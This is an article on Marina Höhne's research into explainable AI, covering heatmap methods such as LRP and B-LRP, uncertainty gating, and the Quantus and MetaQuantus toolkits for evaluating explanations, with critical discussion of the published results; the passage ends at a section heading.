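# Marina Höhne on reliable explanations as a basis for trustworthy AI

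## What Höhne argues, and the background to it

Explainable AI is the study of methods that show why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Marina Höhne, a German researcher in this field, argues that people should know how a model behaves before they use it where mistakes are dangerous, and that explanations can help them learn this. But explanations can also be wrong, so she and her co-authors want researchers to test them and to show users how uncertain the explanations are.

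Höhne studied technomathematics in Aachen and Berlin, then spent two years at the company Ottobock in Austria, working on the control of prostheses. She received her doctorate in explainable AI from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) in 2017. In February 2020 she started her own group there, the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab, with a four-year, two-million-euro grant from the German research ministry, according to *Intelligent machines also need control* (2021) from the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). She joined BIFOLD as a junior fellow in 2021. Since November 2022 she has headed the data science department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) in Potsdam and held a chair at the University of Potsdam. ATB announced the joint appointment in *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy*.

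### Explanation methods, heatmaps and the missing answer key

VGG16, an image-recognition network trained on photos from the large ImageNet collection, correctly classifies a photograph of a castle and a gas lamppost as "castle", but this label doesn't show which parts of the picture led to it. An explanation method is a procedure for showing what a trained model's output depends on. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020), which Höhne co-wrote, applied one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to this photograph. LRP gives every pixel a relevance score, and a heatmap shows pixels that counted in favour of "castle" in red and pixels that counted against it in blue. Both the castle and the lamppost were red in the heatmap.

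LRP starts from the network's score for "castle" and works backwards. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up signals from the layer before it. Each signal is the sending unit's value multiplied by a weight learned in training. In its basic form, LRP divides a unit's relevance among its senders in proportion to their signals. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two senders contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and the procedure ends when it reaches the pixels. Teams at TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute developed LRP in 2015, according to BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-led that work, also headed the group in which Höhne wrote her doctorate.

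The castle heatmap is a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes what the model has learned overall. One global technique, activation maximisation, generates an artificial image that activates a chosen unit of the network as strongly as possible. BIFOLD's *Shining a light into the black box of AI systems* (2022) includes such images for the classes "pug" and "Persian cat", which show roughly which features the network associates with each animal. The difference matters to Höhne because a heatmap comes with a prediction, when the model is already in use, and she wants to know how the model behaves before then.

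The heatmap alone cannot show whether marking the lamppost red was a mistake. The network may have used only the castle, in which case LRP's heatmap was wrong. Or it may have learned that castles tend to stand near old street lamps, in which case the heatmap was correct and the network's reasoning was poor. The classification can be checked against a ground truth, a known correct answer, because a person looked at the photograph and labelled it, but no ground truth exists for the explanation. A person could outline the castle, but the outline would record what that person thinks should matter rather than what the network used. Although all the weights are open to inspection, there are far too many of them for anyone to read off the network's reasons.

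Researchers can get around this in part by building artificial tasks where they know the right explanation in advance, though a method that succeeds on such a task may still fail on a real network. Otherwise they depend on indirect signs, and two of these, faithfulness and stability, recur in Höhne's work. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model used. Researchers estimate it, for example, by deleting the pixels with the highest relevance and measuring how far the model's score falls. Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful if it is wrong in the same way every time.

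### The argument in steps

Höhne does not seem to have laid out her whole argument in one publication. The version below combines statements she made alone with papers she co-wrote between 2020 and 2026.

1. **People need to know how a model behaves before they use it in safety-critical areas.** This is Höhne's own statement. In BIFOLD's profile of November 2021 she named medicine and autonomous driving as examples and said: "We need to know how the model behaves before we use it". The purpose she gave was to minimise the risk of misbehaviour. She repeated the sentence almost word for word when ATB appointed her a year later.

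2. **Explanations should supply that knowledge, and heatmaps alone do not supply enough of it.** This too is her own. Existing methods can show whether the nose or the ear of a dog influenced a classification, she said in the 2021 profile, but no single method gives a holistic understanding of a model. Höhne, in *Explaining 4.0*, the short final report on the ministry-funded project she led from 2020, accordingly describes its goal as global explanation beyond heatmaps.

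3. **Explanations can be wrong or uncertain, and people who believe them blindly will trust them too much.** Here the sources are joint papers. Bykov and colleagues warned in 2020 that "a blind belief in explanations" can lead to "excessive unwarranted trust". Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, named two origins of unreliable explanations: uncertainty that comes from the model, and biases of the explanation technique itself.

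4. **Researchers must therefore test explanation methods.** Höhne and six co-authors wrote this in their summary of Quantus, a software toolkit for such tests, which BIFOLD printed in 2022. Their reason was that people expect explainability to strengthen trust in AI. That makes it "necessary", they wrote, to review and compare the methods systematically and confirm that they are correct.

5. **Explanations should also show how uncertain they are.** The 2020 paper proposes a way to do this with Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution, so that one can draw many slightly different models and compare their heatmaps. By 2026 Mikriukov and colleagues were suggesting that a measure of the model's uncertainty could accompany any explanation as "a continuous reliability indicator".

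Explanations can reveal faults that an accuracy figure cannot, which seems the best reason for wanting them before a model goes into use. An obvious objection to the second step is that one can already learn a good deal about a model's behaviour by running it on thousands of test cases and counting the errors. But test cases often come from the same source as the training data and share its flaws. A classifier that recognises horse pictures by a photographer's watermark will score well on a test set with the same watermark. Explanations are still not a substitute for ordinary testing, and Höhne does not propose them as one.

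Step 3 contains two claims with uneven support. The first, that explanations go wrong, is a technical claim that researchers can measure. The second is that people then trust them too much, and the 2020 paper neither includes nor cites a user study to support this. Its broader impact statement even treats the danger rather lightly. It says that a failure to give a good explanation would have no direct consequences as long as people used the explanation to support a decision and did not let it make the decision. But decision support is exactly the setting in which blind belief could do harm. A pathologist who trusts a wrong heatmap may examine the wrong piece of tissue, even though the pathologist still makes the final diagnosis.

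The remedies in steps 4 and 5 cannot replace each other. A test usually scores an explanation method over many cases, whereas a statement of uncertainty applies to a single explanation. Suppose a hundred slightly different models all produce a heatmap with a red lamppost, so the explanation looks certain. If LRP itself is biased towards objects with sharp edges, all hundred heatmaps may still contain the same error. A measure of the model's uncertainty directly addresses only the first of the two sources of error that Mikriukov and colleagues name.

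### How far her wording goes

Höhne does not claim in her published statements that explanations are useful *only* if someone has evaluated them. The strongest wording on testing is "necessary", in the Quantus summary, which seven people signed. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) use stronger language about transparency in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, the follow-up to the 2020 paper, where they call the transparency of the decision-making model "mandatory" in security-critical applications. This is a requirement for models, and it doesn't specify how good an explanation has to be to count as transparency. The follow-up's introduction also no longer contains the warning about blind belief. Höhne tends to be milder when she speaks alone. In the ATB announcement, she asked for "a certain transparency of the model".

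Höhne comes closest to the sharper claim in *Explaining4.0*, the long final report on her project, for which she alone is responsible. In it she describes a fundamental problem of explainable AI as still unsolved, namely how to judge the quality of an explanation when no ground-truth explanation exists. In ordinary supervised learning, she writes, researchers compare predictions with annotated data, but explainability has no generally accepted reference of that kind. She calls a method for checking the evaluation metrics themselves a decisive advance, especially for safety-critical applications.

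Höhne does not add that an unevaluated explanation is worthless. If it were, and evaluation remains unsolved, no explanation of a real network would currently be worth anything, including those from her own project. She describes scientists who already use explanations in climate research and check them critically with the tools available, which suggests that the explanations have some value. Her account is a final report to the ministry that funded the work, so she has every reason to present the problem as important and the results as a success. Its description of the open problem is more informative than its praise for the tools, because admitting that the central question is unsolved does not obviously benefit the project.

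A graded version of the claim fits her work better. Bykov and colleagues observed in 2020 that the field had discussed at length why one should trust a model, and they proposed asking *how much* one can trust it. So an explanation that has passed tests deserves more trust than an untested one, and an explanation on which many sampled models agree deserves more than one on which they differ. An untested explanation may still be useful as a hint to follow up. The watermark in the horse pictures can be treated as such a hint. BIFOLD reports that when researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horses, and when they inserted it into a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Such an experiment tests the suspicion directly, without first scoring the explanation method that raised it.

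The graded version lacks a clear threshold. In her statements, Höhne does not specify how faithful or stable an explanation must be before a doctor may rely on it, or how much uncertainty is too much. In the 2020 paper, users can choose a more cautious or a riskier explanation depending on how much certainty they need. This is sensible up to a point, since screening for cancer and confirming a diagnosis tolerate different errors. As it stands, though, the argument covers what developers should measure and leaves others to decide what is good enough.

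### Regulation

Law plays a small part in Höhne's work, though it might be one place to look for such a threshold. The 2020 paper says that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires transparency from AI-based decision-making systems, but it cites no particular article, and the introduction to the 2021 follow-up leaves the GDPR out. The EU's AI Act is more specific. It came into effect on 1 August 2024 and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes. According to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on AI governance, Article 13 of the Act requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, to interpret its outputs, and Article 14 requires human oversight. These duties are not yet binding. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December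 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Höhne's concern bears on Article 13, since a misleading heatmap would hardly help a deployer to interpret an output, but she appears to have published nothing on the AI Act or on how an audit should treat explanations. Her nearest remarks are general. Her short final report mentions algorithmic accountability and new ways to validate safety-critical systems, and her long one describes a tool for finding false correlations inside networks as an important contribution to auditing such systems, without naming a law, an auditor or a standard that an explanation would have to meet.

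## Measuring how uncertain an explanation is, 2020 to 2026

Höhne argues for two remedies, showing uncertainty and testing systematically, and the work on uncertainty came first. In June 2020, Bykov and colleagues proposed Bayesian layer-wise relevance propagation (B-LRP), which produces a range of heatmaps for each prediction instead of just one.

### B-LRP step by step

B-LRP draws many slightly different networks from a Bayesian neural network and explains each of them. It also works on the many ordinary networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a different part of the network, and the runs can serve as approximate draws from a Bayesian network. All the 2020 experiments used this method,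 which needs no retraining.

For a single image the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the image through the network many times with dropout on. For the ImageNet photographs the team used 100 runs.
2. Apply LRP to each run, which gives 100 heatmaps.
3. For every pixel, sort its 100 relevance scores and pick a percentile. A pixel with a positive score at the 5th percentile has a positive score in about 95 of the 100 heatmaps.

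In an invented example, 10 of the 100 sampled networks give a pixel a relevance of −0.2, 60 give it 0.3 and 30 give it 0.5. The mean is 0.31, so an averaged heatmap shows the pixel in red. The 5th percentile is −0.2, so the 5th-percentile heatmap shows it in blue. If all 100 networks give a second pixel 0.31, it has the same mean but is red at every percentile.

The lamppost in the castle photograph behaves like the first pixel. It turns blue at the 5th percentile, while the castle stays red. Blue here means only that at least about one in twenty sampled networks gave a negative score, whereas in an ordinary heatmap it means that the pixel counted against "castle". The lamppost may still have counted towards "castle" in most of the networks. The new heatmap is therefore more cautious than the old one, but not necessarily more correct. It also doesn't show the scores of any single network,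 because each pixel's 5th percentile can come from a different one.

Bykov and colleagues tested the method with pixel-flipping, a form of the deletion test for faithfulness that replaces pixels with random values one by one, starting with the most relevant. They used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 300 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. On both sets, the 5th-percentile heatmap beat standard LRP, mainly over the first 12% of pixels, while the 50th-percentile heatmap performed much like standard LRP. The team published the results as curves and gave no figure for the size of the gain. The flipping tests used a simpler variant of LRP than the one used for the castle heatmaps.

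In a further experiment, the team trained a network on a photo collection that includes the watermarked horse pictures. The watermark was still red at the 5th percentile, which means that nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. The explanation was certain in that sense, although the watermark is a bad reason for the answer "horse".

### The claim to be first

Schwab and Karlen's *CXPlain*, a 2019 paper at the NeurIPS conference, attached an uncertainty interval to every relevance score. Their method trains a second model to explain the first, repeats the training on random resamples of the data, and uses the spread of the resulting scores as the interval. Bykov and colleagues did not cite *CXPlain* in 2020, and they claimed too much when they wrote that they knew of no earlier work on explaining neural networks that quantified the uncertainty of explanations. In 2021 the team made a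 narrower claim, to have been the first to explain Bayesian neural networks, which *CXPlain* does not contradict.

Schwab and Karlen measure how explanations vary across explainers of one fixed model, whereas B-LRP measures how they vary across models under one fixed explainer. The earlier paper, *CXPlain*, also checks whether its uncertainty estimates track errors in the explanation, which the 2020 paper does not. On 100 MNIST images, it compared the width of each pixel's interval with the error in that pixel's importance rank, using the change in the model's output when the pixel was masked as the reference. Wider intervals went with larger errors, even with only five explainers. B-LRP's pixel-flipping tests show that cautious heatmaps select better pixels, but not that the pixels B-LRP marks as uncertain are the ones LRP gets wrong.

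### Union and intersection heatmaps

In the 2021 follow-up, Bykov and colleagues renamed the 5th-percentile heatmap the "intersection", since it keeps the features that almost all sampled networks use. The 95th-percentile heatmap became the "union", which adds features that only a few of them use. In one cat photograph, the intersection marks only the eyes and nose, while the union also includes the whiskers, which the average heatmap leaves out.

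Percentiles treat each pixel separately, so they hide which features go together. The team therefore also sorted the sampled heatmaps into groups. For one image of a pair of trousers it found seven groups, each perhaps reflecting a different way of reaching the same answer. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, 2023), which Höhne also co-wrote, extended this study of diversity from single predictions to a global view of what the networks learn.

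For the main test the team pasted digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit could help the network and the right region was known. It made 100 heatmaps for each of 10,000 images and scored them in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of positive relevance that lies on the digit. AUC is the chance that a random digit pixel ranks above a random background pixel, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With dropout, the results were:

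| Heatmap | Mass accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The intersection seldom marks the background but misses much of the digit, while the union covers the digit but also marks pixels beyond its edges. But an AUC of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, probably because the relevance scores vary most on the digit. A low percentile would then push the scores of digit pixels below those of the background, which stay near zero, and a high percentile would lift them above. If so, the union's good AUC partly reflects where the sampled networks disagree, not only what they use.

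The intersection also did worse with Laplace approximation, another way of sampling networks. Its mass accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the standard heatmap, although Bykov and colleagues describe the intersection as clearly the best on this measure. The standard deviation was 0.41, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.78. So roughly a fifth of the images must have scored close to zero, presumably because no useful pixel remained positive.

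### Diagnosis and screening

In BIFOLD's 2021 profile, Höhne suggested medical uses for both kinds of heatmap. Those with high certainty could point to the tissue most likely to be cancerous and speed up diagnosis. Those with high uncertainty could help in screening, where the aim is to miss nothing.

Bykov and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 22,302 tissue patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Pathologists had marked the cancer cells, and the test measured how well each heatmap ranked those cells above the rest. The standard heatmap had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the 5th percentile heatmap and 0.72 for the 95th.

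These figures favour the screening use. On this measure the intersection finds cancer cells less well than the ordinary heatmap does, and the team published no mass accuracy for tissue, the score that would support the diagnostic use. The evidence for screening is also incomplete, because the team scored only patches that contained cancer. The results therefore don't show how much healthy tissue a union heatmap would mark in a patient without a tumour. The team also did not measure whether pathologists worked faster or missed less.

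The percentiles also depend on how well the sampling approximates a true Bayesian network. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk and colleagues (2025) found that several common approximations, including Laplace, violate the consistency expected of Bayesian methods. It is therefore safer to read "95%" as a share of sampled networks than as a probability that the pixel matters. Bykov and colleagues claimed less in the journal version of their 2021 paper, published in September 2025, than in the preprint. They had announced "more effective and insightful explanations" in the preprint's abstract, but in the journal version they wrote that the framework "may support the visualization of explanation stability".

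### NoiseGrad averages the variation away

In *NoiseGrad* (2022), Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, again including Höhne, also made many versions of a network, but averaged their heatmaps into one. NoiseGrad makes each version by multiplying every weight by a random number close to 1. Bykov and colleagues recommend adding noise until the network's accuracy above chance falls by about 5%, and they found that ten versions were enough. A variant, FusionGrad, also adds noise to the input image.

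On 256 images of digits on photographic backgrounds, NoiseGrad raised the localisation score, which measures how well the heatmap locates the digit, from 0.73 to 0.83. NoiseGrad also reduced a measure of instability from 0.076 to 0.022, and FusionGrad reduced it to 0.015. Faithfulness improved much less, from 0.34 to 0.36 with NoiseGrad and to 0.37 with FusionGrad.

Averaging has some theoretical support, since Bykov and colleagues proved in 2021 that for several methods, including basic LRP, the average of the heatmaps is the explanation of the average prediction. But an average hides how much the heatmaps disagree. The two invented pixels above both have a mean of 0.31, so NoiseGrad would give them the same shade of red. NoiseGrad may well produce a better single heatmap, but it loses the information that B-LRP was designed to show.

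### Uncertainty gating

By 2026 the question was whether to produce an explanation at all. Mikriukov and colleagues hypothesize that explanations are unstable and unfaithful wherever the model has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from its limited knowledge. One can estimate this uncertainty before making any explanation, for example from how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Cases below an uncertainty threshold get an explanation that takes little computation. Cases above it either go to a more thorough method that takes more computation or, when computing time is short, get no explanation for now, which the paper calls deferral.

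The cost of deferral, relative to explaining everything, is

q = m/d + (1 − ν)

where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate the uncertainty of one case, d the number needed to explain it, and ν the share of cases deferred. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input, uses 5,000 runs in these experiments. Estimating uncertainty by dropout takes 50. Deferring half the cases therefore costs 50/5,000 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the original amount. The gate saves work only if ν is larger than m/d.

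The study used four tabular datasets (wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and *E. coli* proteins) and one of tomato leaf photographs. The researchers trained five kinds of model on the tables, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and an image network on the leaves. Two of the five, both built from boosted decision trees, had no uncertainty estimate that was quick to compute, so the researchers took one from a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees). The explanation methods included LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features according to their average contribution.

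To compute the correlations, the authors disturbed up to 100 test cases per dataset, mostly at seven strengths. At each strength they calculated the model's average uncertainty and the average similarity between the feature rankings before and after the disturbance. In nearly all settings uncertainty rose as similarity fell, with correlations below −0.6. The correlations were weaker when features were shuffled between cases and for the small *E. coli* dataset. For the leaf photographs the correlation was −1.0.

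That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares only seven pairs of averages, and more noise makes a model less certain and its explanations less stable. Uncertainty and instability would rise together even if uncertainty could not identify any individual bad explanation. The authors therefore ran a stricter test on the wine, bean and rice data, with 50 cases each of low, medium and high uncertainty. SHAP explanations were clearly least stable in the high group on all three datasets. The authors did not run this test on the photographs, for which they showed only a few example heatmaps.

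The next experiment measured the gate's precision and recall on 500 test cases at ten noise levels, 5,000 samples in all. An explanation counted as stable if its ranking of features had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 with the undisturbed ranking. Precision is the share of kept explanations that are stable, and recall is the share of stable explanations that the gate keeps.

| Deferred | Wine: precision / recall | Bean: precision / recall | Rice: precision / recall |
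|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.648 / 0.904 | 0.890 / 0.987 | 0.937 / 0.962 |
| 30% | 0.687 / 0.746 | 0.989 / 0.854 | 0.998 / 0.797 |
| 50% | 0.735 / 0.570 | 0.996 / 0.614 | 1.000 / 0.570 |
| 70% | 0.788 / 0.367 | 1.000 / 0.370 | 1.000 / 0.342 |
| 90% | 0.932 / 0.144 | 1.000 / 0.123 | 1.000 / 0.114 |

For rice, all 2,500 explanations kept at 50% deferral are stable. They make up only 57% of the stable explanations, which implies a total of about 4,386. The gate therefore deferred about 1,886 stable explanations, three quarters of those it held back. Without the gate, 88% of explanations would have been stable. Deferring 30% seems a better trade-off, because it lets through only about seven unstable explanations and holds back some 890 stable ones. For wine, more than a quarter of the explanations kept at 50% deferral are still unstable.

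The gate can also fail to improve stability. When Mikriukov and colleagues used LIME to explain a neural network's wine predictions, mean stability fell from 0.747 without deferral to 0.725 at 50% deferral and 0.722 at 70%. They call this near-constant and write that the saving comes without a loss of quality. The loss is small, but stability falls at every step. With the same combination at 50% deferral, stability rose from 0.635 to 0.692 on the bean data and from 0.751 to 0.811 on the rice data.

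The paper lists several limits. The gate separates cases poorly when a model is about equally uncertain everywhere, as with the wine data. The threshold needs adjusting for each dataset, and a random forest used as a stand-in may be uncertain about different inputs than the original model. The gate may not be worth using with explanation methods that need little compute, and the work covers only classification.

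### An uncertain model and a wrong explanation

All of this work except *CXPlain* uses the model's uncertainty or varies its weights to find unreliable explanations. Both approaches are plausible but imperfect, because an explanation can be stable without being faithful, or correct despite being unstable. Near the boundary between two classes, a small change in the input may change which features the model relies on. A faithful explanation should then change too, but this counts as a failure under the stability score.

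Mikriukov and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They replaced up to five of the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved further for cases with low uncertainty, and they concluded that those explanations were more faithful. However, they measured the squared change in log-odds, a scale that magnifies differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose removing the features brings two predictions down to 50%, one from 99% and the other from 60% (again invented numbers). Both explanations identified the important features equally well, yet the squared change is about 21 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The larger changes may therefore reflect how confident the predictions were to begin with. Removing random features from the same cases would have shown how much of the difference comes from this, but the paper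 doesn't include that comparison.

A second test added columns of pure noise to the data and retrained the models. SHAP assigned more of the relevance to the noise in uncertain cases. The noise is irrelevant to the task by design, which seems to make this a better test, but a retrained model may have learned to use it anyway. SHAP would then be right to report it, and the fault would lie in the model, as it did with the watermark.

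Deferral also withholds explanations when the model is unsure, which may be when a human overseer most needs them. In a screening programme, the pathologist would get no heatmap for the slides on which the model is least certain. This is in tension with Höhne's 2021 suggestion that uncertain explanations could keep doctors from overlooking a tumour. The two ideas are not strictly incompatible, since the 2021 heatmaps show uncertainty for each pixel and the gate uses one number for the whole case. Sending uncertain cases to a more thorough method, or displaying the uncertainty next to the explanation, would suit screening better. But the experiments on cost and quality cover only deferral, and a more thorough method may not help if the instability comes from the model.

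Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, 2025) had already proposed rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, but they treat the uncertainty itself as an explanation. The user learns that the model had too little training on similar cases. That message could be more useful to a pathologist than a missing heatmap, although it doesn't show where on the slide to look.

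## Testing explanation methods, and testing the tests, 2022 to 2026

Different explanation methods can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, including Höhne, show this in *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) for a network that predicts which decade a map of global temperatures comes from. They explained the network's answer for the year 2068 with basic LRP and with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The heatmaps agreed on Australia and the Antarctic but differed in the North Atlantic, and in some areas one was red where the other was blue. A climate scientist who saw only one heatmap might misjudge whether a patch of cooling there had helped the network.

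No ground truth shows which heatmap is correct. Both may be, because the two methods define relevance differently and may show different aspects of the same decision. Höhne and her co-authors therefore compare methods by properties they can measure.

### Quantus

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, collected 27 evaluation metrics in one Python toolkit, which they had first described in a preprint in February 2022. The three other toolkits in their comparison had one or two metrics each. Quantus sorts its metrics into six families:

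| Family | What it measures | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with high relevance affect the model's output more | 9 |
| Localisation | How much of the relevance lies in a region that a person has marked | 6 |
| Robustness (stability) | How far the explanation moves when the input changes slightly | 4 |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation concentrates on a few features | 3 |
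| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a formal rule | 3 |
| Randomisation | How far the explanation changes when someone randomises the model or the labels | 2 |

A good score in one family of tests means little by itself. A method that marked the central pixel of every photograph would be perfectly stable and very simple, but its heatmaps would not depend on the network.

The climate study used a faithfulness test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which works like this:

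1. Explain a temperature map and sort its 13,680 grid points by relevance.
2. Replace the top 1% of the points and run the network again. Record a 1 if it still predicts the same decade and a 0 if it doesn't.
3. Repeat this for the top 2%, 3% and so on up to 50%.
4. Average the results over many maps, draw them as a curve and measure the area under it.

A small area means that the prediction changed early, so the heatmap had found points that mattered. To make the number easier to read, Bommer and colleagues compared it with the area for a random heatmap:

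skill = 1 − (area for the method) / (area for a random heatmap)

If the areas are 0.2 and 0.4, the skill is 0.5. A skill of 0 means that the method did no better than chance.

The weak point of a faithfulness test is that any value replacing the removed points creates an input unlike those the network was trained on, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Hedström and colleagues showed on ImageNet photographs that the choice of replacement can affect how the test ranks explanation methods. They wrote that there is "no one-size-fits-all metric", made the replacement adjustable and built warnings into the toolkit. In her long final report, Höhne counts over 250 citations and 55,000 downloads of the toolkit.

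### How far the metrics disagree

The largest comparison in this section comes from outside Höhne's group. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and point clouds. The table shows how three of the methods ranked on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst), under four metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness.

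| Method | Pixel-flipping | ROAD | Faithfulness correlation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| LRP | 14 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

LRP attention is a variant of LRP for transformers, a type of network that weighs parts of its input against each other. It ranks first among the methods on pixel-flipping but last on sufficiency, where ordinary LRP ranks first. The rankings differ partly because the metrics test different things. Pixel-flipping and ROAD remove the most relevant pixels first. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with more relevance cause larger drops in the model's score. Sufficiency checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction.

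LRP attention has a mean rank of about 7.5 over all eleven faithfulness metrics, which makes it look slightly better than average and hides the disagreement between the metrics. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using many metrics and reporting how far their rankings spread. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for DeepLIFT SHAP and two other methods, but for four others, including plain occlusion (covering parts of the image), they agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases.

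Without a ground truth, however, agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share the same flaw. The three complexity metrics in this benchmark hardly ever disagreed, yet Klein and colleagues distrust them. All three treat each pixel separately, so they score a heatmap with one compact patch as more complex than one with a few scattered dots, while a person would probably say the opposite.

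### MetaQuantus

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, which Höhne also co-wrote, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) addressed how to judge the metrics themselves. In their opening example, one faithfulness metric ranked a method first out of three and another ranked the same method last. They concede that nobody can check directly whether a metric measures what it should, because that too would require a ground truth. Their software, MetaQuantus, instead checks for two kinds of behaviour that a good metric should not show.

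A metric can fail by being oversensitive or indifferent. If someone changes the input or the network's weights so slightly that the predicted class stays the same, the metric's scores should barely move. If the change is disruptive enough to alter the predicted class, the scores should move clearly. For images, a minor change might add noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one might add noise of up to 1.

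MetaQuantus measures both behaviours in two ways, which gives four components between 0 and 1:

- **Similar scores after a minor change.** A statistical test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the scores before and after. The component is the test's average p-value, which is high when the two sets of scores are hard to tell apart.
- **Different scores after a disruptive change.** This is 1 minus the average p-value.
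- **The same ranking after a minor change.** This is the share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its rank.
- **Worse scores after a disruptive change.** This is the share of cases in which the metric's score gets worse.

The average of the four is the meta-consistency score. The authors tested two metrics from each of five families, and on ImageNet they got these scores:

| Family | Better metric | Other metric |
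|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-flipping, 0.698 | Faithfulness correlation, 0.480 |
| Randomisation | Weight randomisation, 0.697 | Random logit, 0.604 |
| Complexity | Sparseness, 0.636 | Entropy, 0.562 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate, 0.615 | Max-sensitivity, 0.610 |
| Localisation | Relevance mass accuracy, 0.580 | Pointing game, 0.537 |

Across all four image datasets, the robustness and randomisation families of tests did best and the complexity family did worst. The pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant pixel lies on the object, responded too little to disruptive changes. Its score got worse in only 20% of cases after one kind of change and 3% after the other. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the regions marked as objects are too large. If a box covers a third of the image, even a poor heatmap's most relevant pixel will often fall inside it.

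The paper's own checks provide a baseline for the summary score. They include a useless metric that returns the same scores whatever the explanation. It got 1 on both components for minor changes and 0 on both for disruptive ones, an average of 0.5. Faithfulness correlation, a published and widely used metric, scored slightly lower than that. Its rankings were also no more consistent than chance. The ImageNet test compared three explanation methods, so random ranking would keep a method's rank a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation scored 0.34 and 0.33 in the two kinds of test, while pixel-flipping scored 0.71 and 0.72.

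The p-value component is hard to interpret. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A good metric whose scores vary slightly should therefore get about 0.5 on this component, and 15 of the 20 ImageNet values are between 0.45 and 0.6. This limits such a metric to a total of about 0.88, while the useless constant metric receives the maximum score on the component. The four components are more informative than their average, and the authors say that both kinds of test are necessary to expose a bad metric.

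A more basic limit is that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a "metric" could ignore the heatmap and report how confident the network is in its original answer. It would stay almost the same after a minor change and fall after a disruptive one, so it would probably get a high meta-consistency score. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge the general point and call the validity of metrics an open question. They reply that one can at least rule out unreliable metrics, and that users should combine metrics from several families.

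### The weight-randomisation test and its repair

The weight-randomisation test, one of the best metrics in the MetaQuantus table, needed repair. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a basic check on explanation methods. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the weights erases everything the network learned. If the heatmap still looks the same, it can't have reflected that learning, and may only have traced the edges in the image.

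The test is convincing when a heatmap doesn't change at all, but less so when it is used to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. The MetaQuantus paper notes that several independent groups had found confounding factors, and Höhne reports the criticism that the test's basic assumption was methodologically inadequate. One problem is that noisy heatmaps differ from each other anyway, so a noisy method can seem more sensitive to the weights than it is. The test still received a meta-consistency score of 0.697, which illustrates the gap between reliability and validity.

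Höhne's group developed two new versions, which it presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and at the XAI World Conference in 2024. The "smooth" version averages heatmaps over slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise before the comparison. The "efficient" version randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, because a random network should produce a more disordered heatmap than a trained one. If the heatmap stays just as orderly, its structure probably came from the image or the explanation method.

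Höhne writes that both versions fix weaknesses of the original. The efficient version no longer compares two heatmaps pixel by pixel, but it needs a good measure of complexity, which could be a problem for some data. In the climate study, the entropy of all the heatmaps was close to that of random values, which leaves little room for it to rise after randomisation.

### One criterion or several

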